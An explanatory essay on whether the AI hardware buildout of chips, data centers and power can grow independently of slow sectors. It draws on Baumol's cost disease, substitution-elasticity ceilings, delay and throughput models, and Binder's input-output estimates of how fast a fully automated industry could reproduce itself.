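# Whether the AI buildout of chips, data centers and power can grow independently of slow sectors

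## The loop and the sectors it draws on

The AI buildout is the construction of chip factories, data centers and power supplies for training and running AI. It is partly an ordinary construction boom and partly a production loop, in which more computing capacity makes better AI possible, and better AI might help design and build more computing capacity, along with the factories and power plants behind it. The loop draws on slow sectors, the industries and institutions whose output grows slowly because their work is hard to automate or speed up, such as planning offices, courts, grid operators, mines and the building trades. The dispute is over how much faster than these sectors the loop can grow, and for how long.

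### Once round the loop

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers. Their most important products for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform trillions of calculations per second. Nvidia designs most GPUs, and other firms manufacture them. A GPU cannot run at full speed without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. The Federal Reserve (2026) described this memory as a constraint that is starting to bind as AI models grow. It also noted that two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory. Chip factories need refined minerals, industrial gases, building permits and construction crews from outside the loop.

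Assemblers then mount the processors in servers, which sit in racks about the size of a refrigerator. Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, counts them in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The second figure is based on the assumption that chips enter use about three months after sale.

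Servers need a data center, and building one depends on slow sectors. The developer must buy land, obtain planning and environmental permits, and compete with other employers for electricians and pipefitters. Much of these workers' time goes to the cooling system, in which liquid coolant absorbs heat as it flows through metal plates, then passes it to a separate stream of water that releases it outdoors. Less than half of an AI data center's electricity goes to the chips, as Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

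Data centers get electricity from the grid or from generators on site. A grid connection depends on utility studies, regulators, and new lines and transformers. On-site generation, now mostly from natural gas, avoids much of that wait but still needs turbines, fuel and air-pollution permits. Slow grid connections have led developers, mostly in the United States, to plan many on-site gas projects, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. IEA satellite tracking shows that many of these projects are still at an early stage.

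Once powered, the hardware trains new AI models and runs finished ones for users, which the industry calls inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its capacity roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

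Users are also an outside input, though what they supply is money. People disagree about whether a loop of this kind needs them. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, objected that production exists because some person wants the product, so growth cannot exceed the growth of human wants. Someone replied with the example of a person building ever larger automated factories on an alien planet, where the natives' wishes hardly matter. The reply is right that an owner can choose to reinvest everything, but it describes 2026 poorly because the owners are companies with shareholders.

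The half of the capacity used for research is supposed to feed back into hardware production. Most of it goes to experiments and to models that are never released, and only a small part goes to final training runs. If AI systems learned from this work how to design better chips, cooling systems and turbines, and could direct machines to build them, the loop would extend to making the physical equipment that AI depends on.

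At present the loop closes mainly through money. Users pay for AI services, cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia places orders with its own suppliers. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and the company attributed the rise mostly to multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. To fill these orders, memory makers have to build factories with human crews.

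Sales do not cover the full cost of the buildout. An article on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion of market value because of AI"), cites *Financial Times* figures for free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays for its operations and investments. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have both announced large sales of securities. The buildout therefore depends on investors as well as on other outside suppliers, such as electricians.

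### What AI does and what people still do

AI's clearest contribution so far is to software. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. He also credits AI systems with original proofs of long-open mathematical problems, which, like coding, belong to the research step.

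Binder expects a great deal from AI, which makes his concessions useful. He compares an AI agent running a small shop to a child at a lemonade stand, and reports that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but he writes that the factories and machines that would automate production do not yet exist. Ostrovsky mentions that older kinds of machine learning could make cooling systems and power grids more efficient, but treats this mostly as a potential saving.

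People still pour the concrete, pull the cable, install the turbines and maintain the chip factories. They also negotiate for land, grant or refuse permits, and decide what to build.

### The loop's present size

The total power capacity of AI data centers reached about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is close to the peak demand of New York State. To get the figure, Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of each type of chip by the number sold, then multiplied the result by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and the rest. Since some of those chips were still waiting for a building, actual use must have been lower. For comparison, data centers of every kind consumed about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 by the IEA's estimate, which Our World in Data reproduces in *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. That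 works out at an average of 55 gigawatts around the clock. (A wider count that includes cryptocurrency mining gives 788 terawatt-hours.)

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this spending is unrelated to AI.

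The loop is still a small part of the American economy. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate includes data-center construction, networking equipment, and any business spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that this computer spending may include some ordinary office computing.

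### Baumol's cost disease

The standard reason to doubt that a fast industry can grow independently of slow ones comes from the economist William Baumol. Some work, such as playing a string quartet, takes as many hours today as it did a century ago, but the people who do it still expect their wages to keep up with everyone else's. The price of their work therefore rises relative to the price of goods that factories make ever more cheaply.

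An invented economy has 200 workers who make two products, servers and wiring jobs. Customers always buy one wiring job with each server, because an unwired server is useless. At first, each product takes one worker one week. Every ten years, the server makers halve the labor needed per server, while a wiring job still takes one worker a week. The server makers' wages double each decade along with their productivity, and the electricians get the same raise because they would otherwise leave to make servers.

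| Year | Weekly wage | Price of a server | Price of a wiring job | Pairs made per week | Share of workers on wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 133 | 67% |
| 20 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 160 | 80% |
| 30 | $8,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | 178 | 89% |

Output grows by 33% in the first decade, 20% in the next and 11% in the third. It can never pass 200 pairs a week, which is what the workforce would produce if servers took no labor to make and everyone worked as an electrician. The factory keeps improving at the same pace throughout, but its improvements add less and less to output.

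Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested Baumol's predictions on data for US industries from 1948 to 2001. As predicted, the relative prices of technologically stagnant industries clearly rose. Their real output fell relative to that of other industries, so buyers did not consume fast and slow products in fixed proportions. Outside manufacturing, technologically progressive industries tended to have slower growth in hours and employment. Nordhaus also found that stagnant industries took a larger share of the economy over the second half of the twentieth century, which tended to lower overall productivity growth.

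### A fast part of a slow economy

Baumol's argument predicts that the economy's average growth will fall toward the pace of its slow industries, but one industry can still grow much faster in the meantime. Nordhaus's result on real output implies the same, since stagnant industries can only fall behind if others grow faster.

The invented economy reaches its ceiling because it has only 200 workers. Suppose instead that the server business employs only 1% of a country's electricians, and the other 99% wire houses and shops. The server business can then double six times, to 64 times its original size, by outbidding homeowners for electricians. Wiring becomes more expensive for everyone, and some homeowners have to wait, but the server business doesn't face an absolute shortage of electricians until it employs most of them.

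The AI loop looks more like that second case. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) reports that US computing capacity for AI grew by over 200% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the economy around it grew at an ordinary rate. This proves that one part of an economy can grow much faster than the rest from a low base, but it is weaker evidence about what happens later. Starting from 1.4% of GDP, the loop's share would reach about 90% after six doublings. Well before then, the loop would have to supply for itself most of what it now takes from other sectors.

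The buildout's small size also helps only with inputs that are for sale. A developer can hire an electrician away from a housing project, but it cannot pay for an earlier court date.

### Three meanings of independence

People who call the loop independent of slow sectors may have quite different things in mind.

Independence in the strictest sense is self-sufficiency, where the loop takes nothing from outside. Binder claims this for a future in which AI can do all the cognitive work that people do and can therefore operate robots. His automated sector uses no human labor and buys nothing from the rest of the economy, and he calculates that its physical output could double roughly every year. The sector still needs resources from outside to get started. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the existing economy as diverting a fraction of its GDP to the new sector each year, while the sector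 reinvests everything it makes. A larger fraction makes the sector bigger at any given date but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Regulation is harder to model. Binder expects it to slow the process, but he thinks the profits are so large that some state or country would always allow it.

In a looser sense, the loop is independent even if it uses outside inputs, as long as it can buy as much of them as it wants at a higher price. If these inputs make up 10% of the cost of a data center and their price triples, the data center costs 20% more, which investors may well pay. Independence in this sense depends on whether higher prices bring more crews, copper or land, and how soon.

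The third possibility is that outside inputs set the loop's growth rate, in which case the loop cannot grow independently of the sectors that supply them. Suppose installing each gigawatt of new capacity takes 1,000 specialists a full year, nothing can replace them, and their number grows by 5% a year. Once they are all at work, the capacity added each year also grows by 5% a year, however cheap chips become. The specialists' wages could be a tiny fraction of the total cost, so even a loop that makes 99% of its inputs by value could be limited in this way. The share of inputs the loop makes for itself is therefore weak evidence of whether it can grow independently.

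An input can also move from the second condition to the third. The loop can easily hire electricians away from other sectors while it employs few of them, but hiring more becomes much harder once it employs most of them.

### The two camps

Binder and others argue that capable AI would let the loop produce its own workers as well as its machines, so it could grow as fast as it can copy itself. The opposing view is that the scarcest input sets the pace, because abundant automated work cannot make up for slow improvement in the tasks that people still do. The economists Jones and Tonetti have built a formal model of this second view.

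Jones and Tonetti call those tasks "weak links". In their model, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. They describe the numbers as very preliminary and used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds. Their model covers the whole economy, so it does not settle how far the loop could get ahead of the rest of it.

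Binder accepts that cost disease is real and expects human services to become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but he denies that this would stop physical production from expanding. If people must still do one task in twenty, he says, the workers freed by automation from the other nineteen can move to the one that remains, and production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short. The same arithmetic applies in the table above, where people keep one task in two and output can at most double. Cost disease leaves a ceiling in both cases, and the disagreement is over how high it is and whether AI would learn the last tasks before the economy reached it. Binder's figure assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work and will be hired to do it. A redundant programmer may need years to become a licensed electrician, and a county short of permit reviewers has to decide to hire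 more.

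## How a slow input can raise cost, delay growth or cap it

The height of that ceiling depends on how well plentiful inputs can replace a scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If electricians' time becomes 10% more expensive relative to machinery, and builders respond by using 5% less of it relative to machinery, σ is about 0.5. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like the servers and wiring jobs in the invented economy above. When σ is 1 or more, a shortage of one input never caps output.

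### The ceiling formula

Let a builder of data centers use an amount S of one slow input and an amount E of everything else. The constant-elasticity production function gives the builder's output Y as

Y = [a·S^(−k) + b·E^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights a and b reflect how much each input matters. When σ is below 1, k is positive, so the term E^(−k) shrinks toward zero as E grows, and output approaches a ceiling of a^(−1/k) times S.

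To find out how far away that is, one needs the weight a, and prices reveal it. In a competitive market the slow input's share of total cost, s, equals a·(Y/S)^k. Putting this into the previous expression gives the largest factor by which output can rise while S stays fixed:

maximum increase = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Starting cost share | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 times | 4.6 times | 100 times | 100 million times |
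| 5% | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 20 times | 160,000 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 5 times | 625 times |

A forecaster who knows only that an input makes up 5% of costs cannot tell whether it will stop growth almost at once or never matter. If several inputs are fixed at the same time, their cost shares add up. At σ = 0.5, one fixed input with a 5% share limits growth to a twentyfold increase, and five such inputs limit it to a fourfold increase.

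The formula also assumes that s reflects what buyers would be willing to pay. That is reasonable for copper or welders but not for a permit, whose fee is set by law and may be a tiny fraction of what the developer would pay to have it today. The recorded cost share of such an input understates its importance.

Costs rise well before output reaches the ceiling. If output grows by a factor g while S stays the same, the slow input's price relative to the finished product rises by a factor of g^(1/σ), and its share of costs rises by a factor of g^k. At σ = 0.25, doubling output makes the slow input sixteen times as expensive relative to the product and raises its share of costs from 5% to 40%. Reaching 2.5 times the original output requires about four times as much of everything else. The price of an input should therefore rise before the input caps an industry's output, at least where the input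 has a market price.

The ceiling rises at the same rate as the supply of the slow input, and using the input more efficiently has the same effect as having more of it.

### Delay and throughput

Some slow inputs hold up each project without limiting how many can go ahead at once. Suppose the loop's working capacity makes new capacity at a rate a, measured as a fraction of its own size per year, and each addition takes T years to start work. The additions that start work today were begun T years ago, when the loop was smaller by a factor of e^(−rT), where r is its growth rate. So

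r = a·e^(−rT)

Delay alone slows exponential growth but doesn't end it. A loop that makes 0.8 of its own size each year doubles every 0.87 years with no delay, about every 1.2 years with a six-month delay, and about every 1.8 years with a two-year delay. Even if every project took ten years, the loop would double every 4.3 years, which is faster than any large national economy grows today.

The same delay slows a fast loop more than a slow one, so any remaining delay matters more as automation speeds up everything else. A two-year delay barely slows an ordinary industry that adds 5% to itself each year. But if better AI made the loop above ten times as productive, so that it could make eight times its own size in a year, a two-year delay would limit the increase in its growth rate to a factor of 2.7.

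The T in the equation is the time between spending resources and getting working capacity back. When steps run in parallel, only the longest counts toward T, so a developer who waits two years for a transformer and 18 months for a building over the same period loses two years. Developers can apply for some approvals long before they spend much on a site. If filing is cheap and the wait is predictable, the industry can file years ahead for projects it expects to build, and the wait delays it only once, at the start. Filing early doesn't work if the approving office requires a finished design or proof of financing before it starts processing an application.

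A throughput limit is a more serious obstacle. If grid engineers can connect only 60 gigawatts a year, capacity grows by at most 60 gigawatts a year, however large it already is. The table compares three versions of the invented loop, all starting at 30 gigawatts. One has no obstacle, one has a two-year delay and has already settled into steady growth, and one has no delay but cannot add more than 60 gigawatts a year.

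| Year | No obstacle | Two-year delay | At most 60 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW |
| 2 | 150 GW | 64 GW | 130 GW |
| 4 | 740 GW | 135 GW | 250 GW |
| 6 | 3,600 GW | 290 GW | 370 GW |
| 8 | 18,000 GW | 610 GW | 490 GW |
| 10 | 89,000 GW | 1,300 GW | 610 GW |

For the first seven years, the loop with the throughput limit is ahead of the loop with the delay. After that, it falls further behind every year because its growth is linear. If equipment also wears out after five years, the throughput-limited loop levels off at 300 gigawatts, when all 60 gigawatts added each year replace old machines.

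A throughput limit can look like a delay because both make people wait, but a wait that keeps lengthening suggests that an office has run out of capacity. An office that handles 60 gigawatts of applications a year and has a backlog of 120 makes a new applicant wait two years. If developers keep filing for 120 a year, each year the backlog grows by 60 gigawatts and the wait lengthens by a year. Steady waiting times while applications rise would instead suggest a plain delay.

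### Bidding an input away from other buyers

So far, the loop's supply of the slow input has been fixed. Usually only the country's total supply is fixed, and the loop starts by using a small share of it. A buyer who uses 5% of a fixed national supply can double that use 4.3 times before reaching the total (0.05 × 2^4.3 ≈ 1), which takes a little over four years at one doubling a year.

Efficiency gains let the buyer grow considerably more before it reaches the limit. If the amount of the input needed per unit of output falls by 20% each time output doubles, total use rises 1.6-fold per doubling, and the buyer gets 6.4 doublings instead of 4.3. With a 30% fall it gets 8.9, enough for output to grow nearly 500-fold instead of 20-fold. With a 50% fall, its total use doesn't rise. New supply helps much less when the buyer is growing this fast. If the national total grows by 3% a year, a buyer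 whose output doubles yearly reaches the limit about two months later.

How much the price rises depends on how reluctant other buyers are to give up the input. Suppose their purchases are inversely proportional to the square root of the price, so that a fourfold price halves what they buy. After 3.4 doublings, the loop has taken half of what they used to buy and the price has quadrupled. If the input began at 5% of the loop's costs, this raises the cost of a data center by 15%. After 4.2 doublings, the loop has taken nine-tenths, the price has risen a hundredfold, and a data center costs almost six times as much. Less than one doubling therefore separates a modest cost increase from a prohibitive one. That AI buyers have coped so far is weak evidence that they can cope with the next few doublings, unless one also knows what share of the supply they already take.

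### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the best-developed case for the slow view by applying the ceiling formula to a whole economy. It models output as a combination of many tasks with σ below 1. Firms use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, and those tasks then improve as fast as the machines do, while people keep doing the weak-link tasks that limit output.

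Two thought experiments by Jones and Tonetti show how much slow inputs can limit growth. In the first, AI takes over everything software now does, which is about 2% of US GDP, and does it with infinite productivity. GDP would rise by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. In the second, AI has infinite productivity at cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 but more than triple at σ = 0.75.

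They calibrate the model on American data from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that over that period, machines improved at the tasks they performed at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But productivity growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, while existing machines improved just as fast, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. This is evidence against the view that cheap computing alone will transform the economy.

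In the simulations, automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to better machines and then to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run this forward in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950, growth creeps up to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. If instead all machines start to improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. (Infinite income is where the equations lead, and a sign that something left out of them would intervene.)

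These futures differ because of the strength of the feedback, which is the sum of two terms divided by the economy's growth rate of 3%. The first term is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, assumed to be 0.5%. The second is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, divided by 1 − σ. If the result is above 1, growth eventually explodes. The business-sector pattern, with 1.7% of tasks automated a year, gives roughly 1, and the computer-industry pattern, with 4%, gives roughly 2. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the business-sector result to 1.3, enough for growth to eventually explode.

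Jones and Tonetti did use 0.5 two months earlier, in the January 2026 version, where they also assumed that machines would improve faster. The gains of 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060 mentioned above come from that version. Growth exploded there too, though only after more than a century. The results also depend heavily on the automation rate that ChatGPT estimated. When Jones and Tonetti halve that rate as a check, the measured advantage of machines over people in the business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

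The economists' formula also helps explain Binder's claim that production could grow twentyfold if people had to keep one task in twenty. With 5% of tasks left to people and σ = 0.3, the formula allows at most a 3.6-fold increase if the amount of human work on those tasks stays fixed. If everyone who used to do the other 95% moves over, twenty times as many people do the remaining work, and the ceiling rises to 72-fold. With σ at zero, the ceiling after the same move is Binder's twentyfold, so on this point he is more cautious than the economists' equation. Retrained workers can't replace copper deposits or lithography machines, so the 3.6-fold ceiling applies to inputs of that kind.

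In a companion paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also concludes that the large gains will come late, because growth speeds up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this belief in weak links explains most of the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the whole model but rejects the forecast. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects robots to match a typical human worker at general labor around 2030. The post cites the rapid lengthening of the tasks AI can complete on a computer and simply claims that the trend carries over to physical work. It also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. As stated, this is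 wrong, because σ governs how tightly any scarce input binds, including energy, which Bayesian Investor expects to be a limit after 2030. A sounder version of the argument is that the labor supply can grow as fast as factories can build robots, so labor would no longer be a slow input.

Jones and Tonetti's model also doesn't quite match the question about the loop. Their economy invests the usual 20% of its output, while an automated loop might reinvest nearly everything. And they measure GDP, which weights each product by what people spend on it. As a fast-improving product gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, so its growth adds less to GDP growth. Coey (2025) points out that measured growth can therefore fall to zero while the quantity of the cheap product grows explosively. A forecast of data center gigawatts depends on quantity. The forecast of 2.5% growth is compatible with a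 very large AI industry, provided the weak links that hold back nursing and teaching don't also hold back the construction of data centers.

### The investment-network evidence

The tasks in that model are hard to replace, but *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth* (Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn, 2026, *Review of Economic Studies*) finds something close to the opposite for the inputs to investment. The paper sorts US production from 1947 to 2020 by what buyers use it for: consumption, new capital, or intermediate inputs such as steel and accounting services that other firms use up. It then examines how readily buyers switch between goods and services within each category.

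The estimate of σ comes from prices and spending. If something gets cheaper and still takes a larger share of the budget, buyers must be shifting toward it by more than its price falls, which means σ is above 1. Services used for investment, mostly software and research, have become cheaper relative to machines and buildings, yet firms spend a larger share of their investment budgets on them. Earlier studies missed this because they used a single price for all services. Only about 5% of service output goes into investment, so the rising price of services such as legal advice outweighed the falling price of software.

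The estimated elasticities are 1.8 to 4.1 for investment, depending on the sector doing the investing, about zero to 0.52 for intermediate inputs, and 0.28 for consumption. Investment spending therefore shifts toward the producers that improve fastest, while spending on intermediate inputs and consumption shifts toward the slowest. Gaggl and colleagues attribute about 20% of US growth per worker since 2000 to the shift within investment. When they project their model to 2070, this shift offsets Baumol's cost disease, and growth rises slightly.

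This is the most encouraging evidence for the fast view, because chip factories, data centers and power plants are all investment. If their inputs substitute for one another as easily as these figures suggest, no single slow input can cap the loop's growth.

However, the estimates are for very broad bundles. Construction is in the same bundle as machinery, so an elasticity of 4 between goods and services doesn't measure whether a machine can replace an electrician. If a company spends more on software and less on trucks, the estimate rises, even though every building the company puts up still needs wiring. The method also keeps the weights in the production function at their 1947 values. Firms bought more software partly because people invented new uses for it, and the calculation counts that as substitution. The study leaves out utilities and oil and gas extraction because energy prices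 are so volatile, but electricity is one of the inputs in dispute for the AI loop. Finally, builders make investment goods from intermediate inputs, and the study finds that goods and services are poor substitutes for each other among those inputs.

So the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jones and Tonetti's σ measures substitution between tasks that all have to be done, while the investment study's σ measures substitution between categories of purchase, whose mix a company can choose.

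### What is known about σ, and over what time

Most direct estimates of σ concern capital and labor in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean of 0.3, and newer work with values of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. In January they had described the same literature as centering on about 0.5. If a slow input makes up 5% of costs, output can rise to at most 20 times its current level when σ is 0.5, but only 3.6 times when σ is 0.3. They also cite computing, which has become enormously more plentiful since 2000 while its share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This is expected if σ is below 1, because the price of a plentiful input then falls faster than its quantity rises.

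None of these studies estimates σ for a building permit, a transformer or an hour of a pipefitter's time. Anyone who applies the ceiling formula to these inputs has to choose σ by judgment, and the right value depends heavily on how long buyers have to adjust.

When a data center is half built, σ is close to zero because its design requires a set number of transformers and hours of electrical work, which extra GPUs can't replace. Over a few years, designers can raise σ by moving wiring work into a factory, generating power on site, or picking a county with shorter queues. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ is also higher when firms can adjust. Between capital and labor as a whole, it is 0.3 if firms keep machines on the tasks they already do, and higher once firms can respond to rising wages by automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates, which include some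 of that response, as upper limits on the σ between tasks.

Over longer periods people invent new substitutes. Coey points out that recordings have become a fairly good replacement even for Baumol's live string quartet. A shortage makes such inventions more profitable, so people put the most effort into getting around the input that most limits output today. A value of σ measured over a year or two is therefore a poor guide to the next twenty years.

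A fast loop, however, gives people less time to adjust. Suppose an input makes up 5% of costs, and σ is 0.1 within a year but would be 0.5 after a decade of redesign. A loop that doubled every year would hit the short-run ceiling of 1.4 times its starting level within six months. At that pace, it would reach even the long-run ceiling of 20 times in 4.3 years, less than halfway through the decade of redesign. An industry growing at 7% a year would take over four decades to grow twentyfold, which would give its engineers enough time for several redesigns.

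## How fast a fully automated industry could reproduce itself

Binder's estimate that a fully automated industry could double roughly every year is the strongest argument yet that the AI buildout can grow independently of slow sectors. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. He then calculates how quickly today's kinds of mines, factories and power plants could build more of the same.

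### An economy with one product

Suppose an economy makes a single all-purpose product worth $100 a year. Production uses up $50 of the product as materials and fuel, and requires equipment worth $70. The equipment wears out at 8% a year, so replacements take another $5.60, which leaves $44.40. If nobody consumes anything, all of that becomes new equipment, and the stock of equipment grows by 63% a year (44.40/70). In symbols,

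growth rate = (1 − a)/b − δ

where a is the output that production uses up per unit made (0.5), b is the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output (0.7), and δ is the rate of wear (0.08). New equipment starts producing at once in this example, so growth compounds continuously. A continuous rate of 0.63 a year means a doubling every 1.1 years.

Real economies with similar equipment grow far more slowly, mainly because people consume most of the output and are needed to run the machines. Binder points out that the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. If the people in the example consumed four-fifths of the $50 that remains after materials, only $4.40 would go to new equipment, and growth would drop to 6%. Saving more wouldn't help much today, because there would be nobody to run the extra machines. Once factories can build their own workers, reinvesting far more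 becomes worthwhile.

### The same sum for 398 industries

To do this calculation for a real economy, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry in a country buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is a good sign for the method, though it was a five-year forecast for an economy growing at an ordinary pace.

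The US government surveys businesses for the tables every five years, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 industries from that set, along with separate figures for each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. Those figures cover only private property, so Binder adds about $7 trillion of highways, water systems and publicly owned power utilities, bringing the total to $34 trillion.

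With many products, a, b and δ become tables of numbers. Let A show how much of each product every industry uses up per dollar of its own output, B how much of each product is in its equipment and buildings per dollar of yearly output, and D how much of each it needs every year for replacements. If x lists the output of every industry, and all of them grow at the same rate g, then

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

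Each dollar of output goes into other products, replaces something worn out, or adds new capacity. In an economy whose industries all depend on one another, only one growth rate, g, lets every industry have a positive size. This rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest the economy can sustain with its given production methods. Mathematically, 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)^(−1)·B, and the matching eigenvector x gives the relative sizes of the industries. An economy that starts with a different mix of industries and invests for long-run growth converges to the mix given by x.

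Labor is free in the simplest version. In the others, Binder includes its cost by adding two industries, robots and computing. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working nearly nonstop replaces about four full-time workers, and that an eight-GPU server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data center, does the thinking of about 130 workers. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates.

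| How hard plants run | Free labor | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's hours | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within today's shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At the expected cost of robots and computing, the economy doubles every 1.2 years operating at today's hours and every ten to eleven months operating round the clock. Binder also uses coarser data to repeat the free-labor calculation for other rich countries. He excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because he distrusts their figures. The remaining results range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54.

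The cost of computing is the least certain number here because it depends on an estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. At Binder's central estimate, a server earns back its cost in under three weeks. If the true requirement were a hundred times higher, it would take almost five years, but Binder tests only a tenfold error. He expects computing costs to fall quickly in any case, as the cost of a given level of AI ability has so far.

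An economy growing at the maximum rate looks very different from today's.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | | 1.4% |
| Data centers | | 0.5% |

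Data centers are a tiny part of Binder's calculation, so it mainly describes heavy industry. Korinek and McKelvey put the growth of US AI computing capacity at over 200% a year. That is a continuous rate above 1.1, well above Binder's 0.79. The buildout can grow faster than the von Neumann rate because chips keep improving, which his calculation excludes, and because it draws on an economy many times its size. A loop that had to make all its own inputs with today's methods would have to grow more slowly.

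### Construction lags, energy and consumption

Binder treats construction time much like the delay in the equation r = a·e^(−rT) above. The lag is the average time that materials sit idle on a site, which is roughly half the construction time because crews install materials gradually. A lag of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment reduces growth from 0.79 a year to 0.66. Lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment reduce it to 0.46, or a doubling every year and a half.

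Six months is optimistic by today's standards. A new data center takes 18 to 24 months, a large transformer two to four years, and a high-voltage line seven to ten years or more, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. But by the same arithmetic, even an average lag of five years on every structure would leave growth at roughly 0.3 a year, a doubling every two and a half years or less. Long waits alone therefore don't refute the argument. Some of the wait for a transformer is a queue for factory space. Binder leaves this queue out because an automated economy would build more transformer factories. That is reasonable for the long run, but less so for the first few years.

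Energy constraints lower the rate more. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal and gas to replace it would do great damage to the climate. If all industry ran on electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45. Even 0.45 is an overestimate, because four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night. With nuclear power, the rate would fall to 0.50. Poorer metal ores would lower the rate by only about 0.02.

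People would also consume some of the output. In the standard economic model of saving, the best growth rate is (λ − ρ)/η, where λ is the von Neumann rate, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In its summary, *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with a growth rate of 0.79 a year, lowers it to 0.70 for costlier mining and energy, and then to 0.59 for lags. Allowing for consumption, using this model, lowers it to 0.32, a doubling every 2.2 years. At today's working hours, the final rate is 0.23, a doubling about every three years. A wholly electric economy would lower growth by much more than the step from 0.79 to 0.70, so 0.32 may be too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

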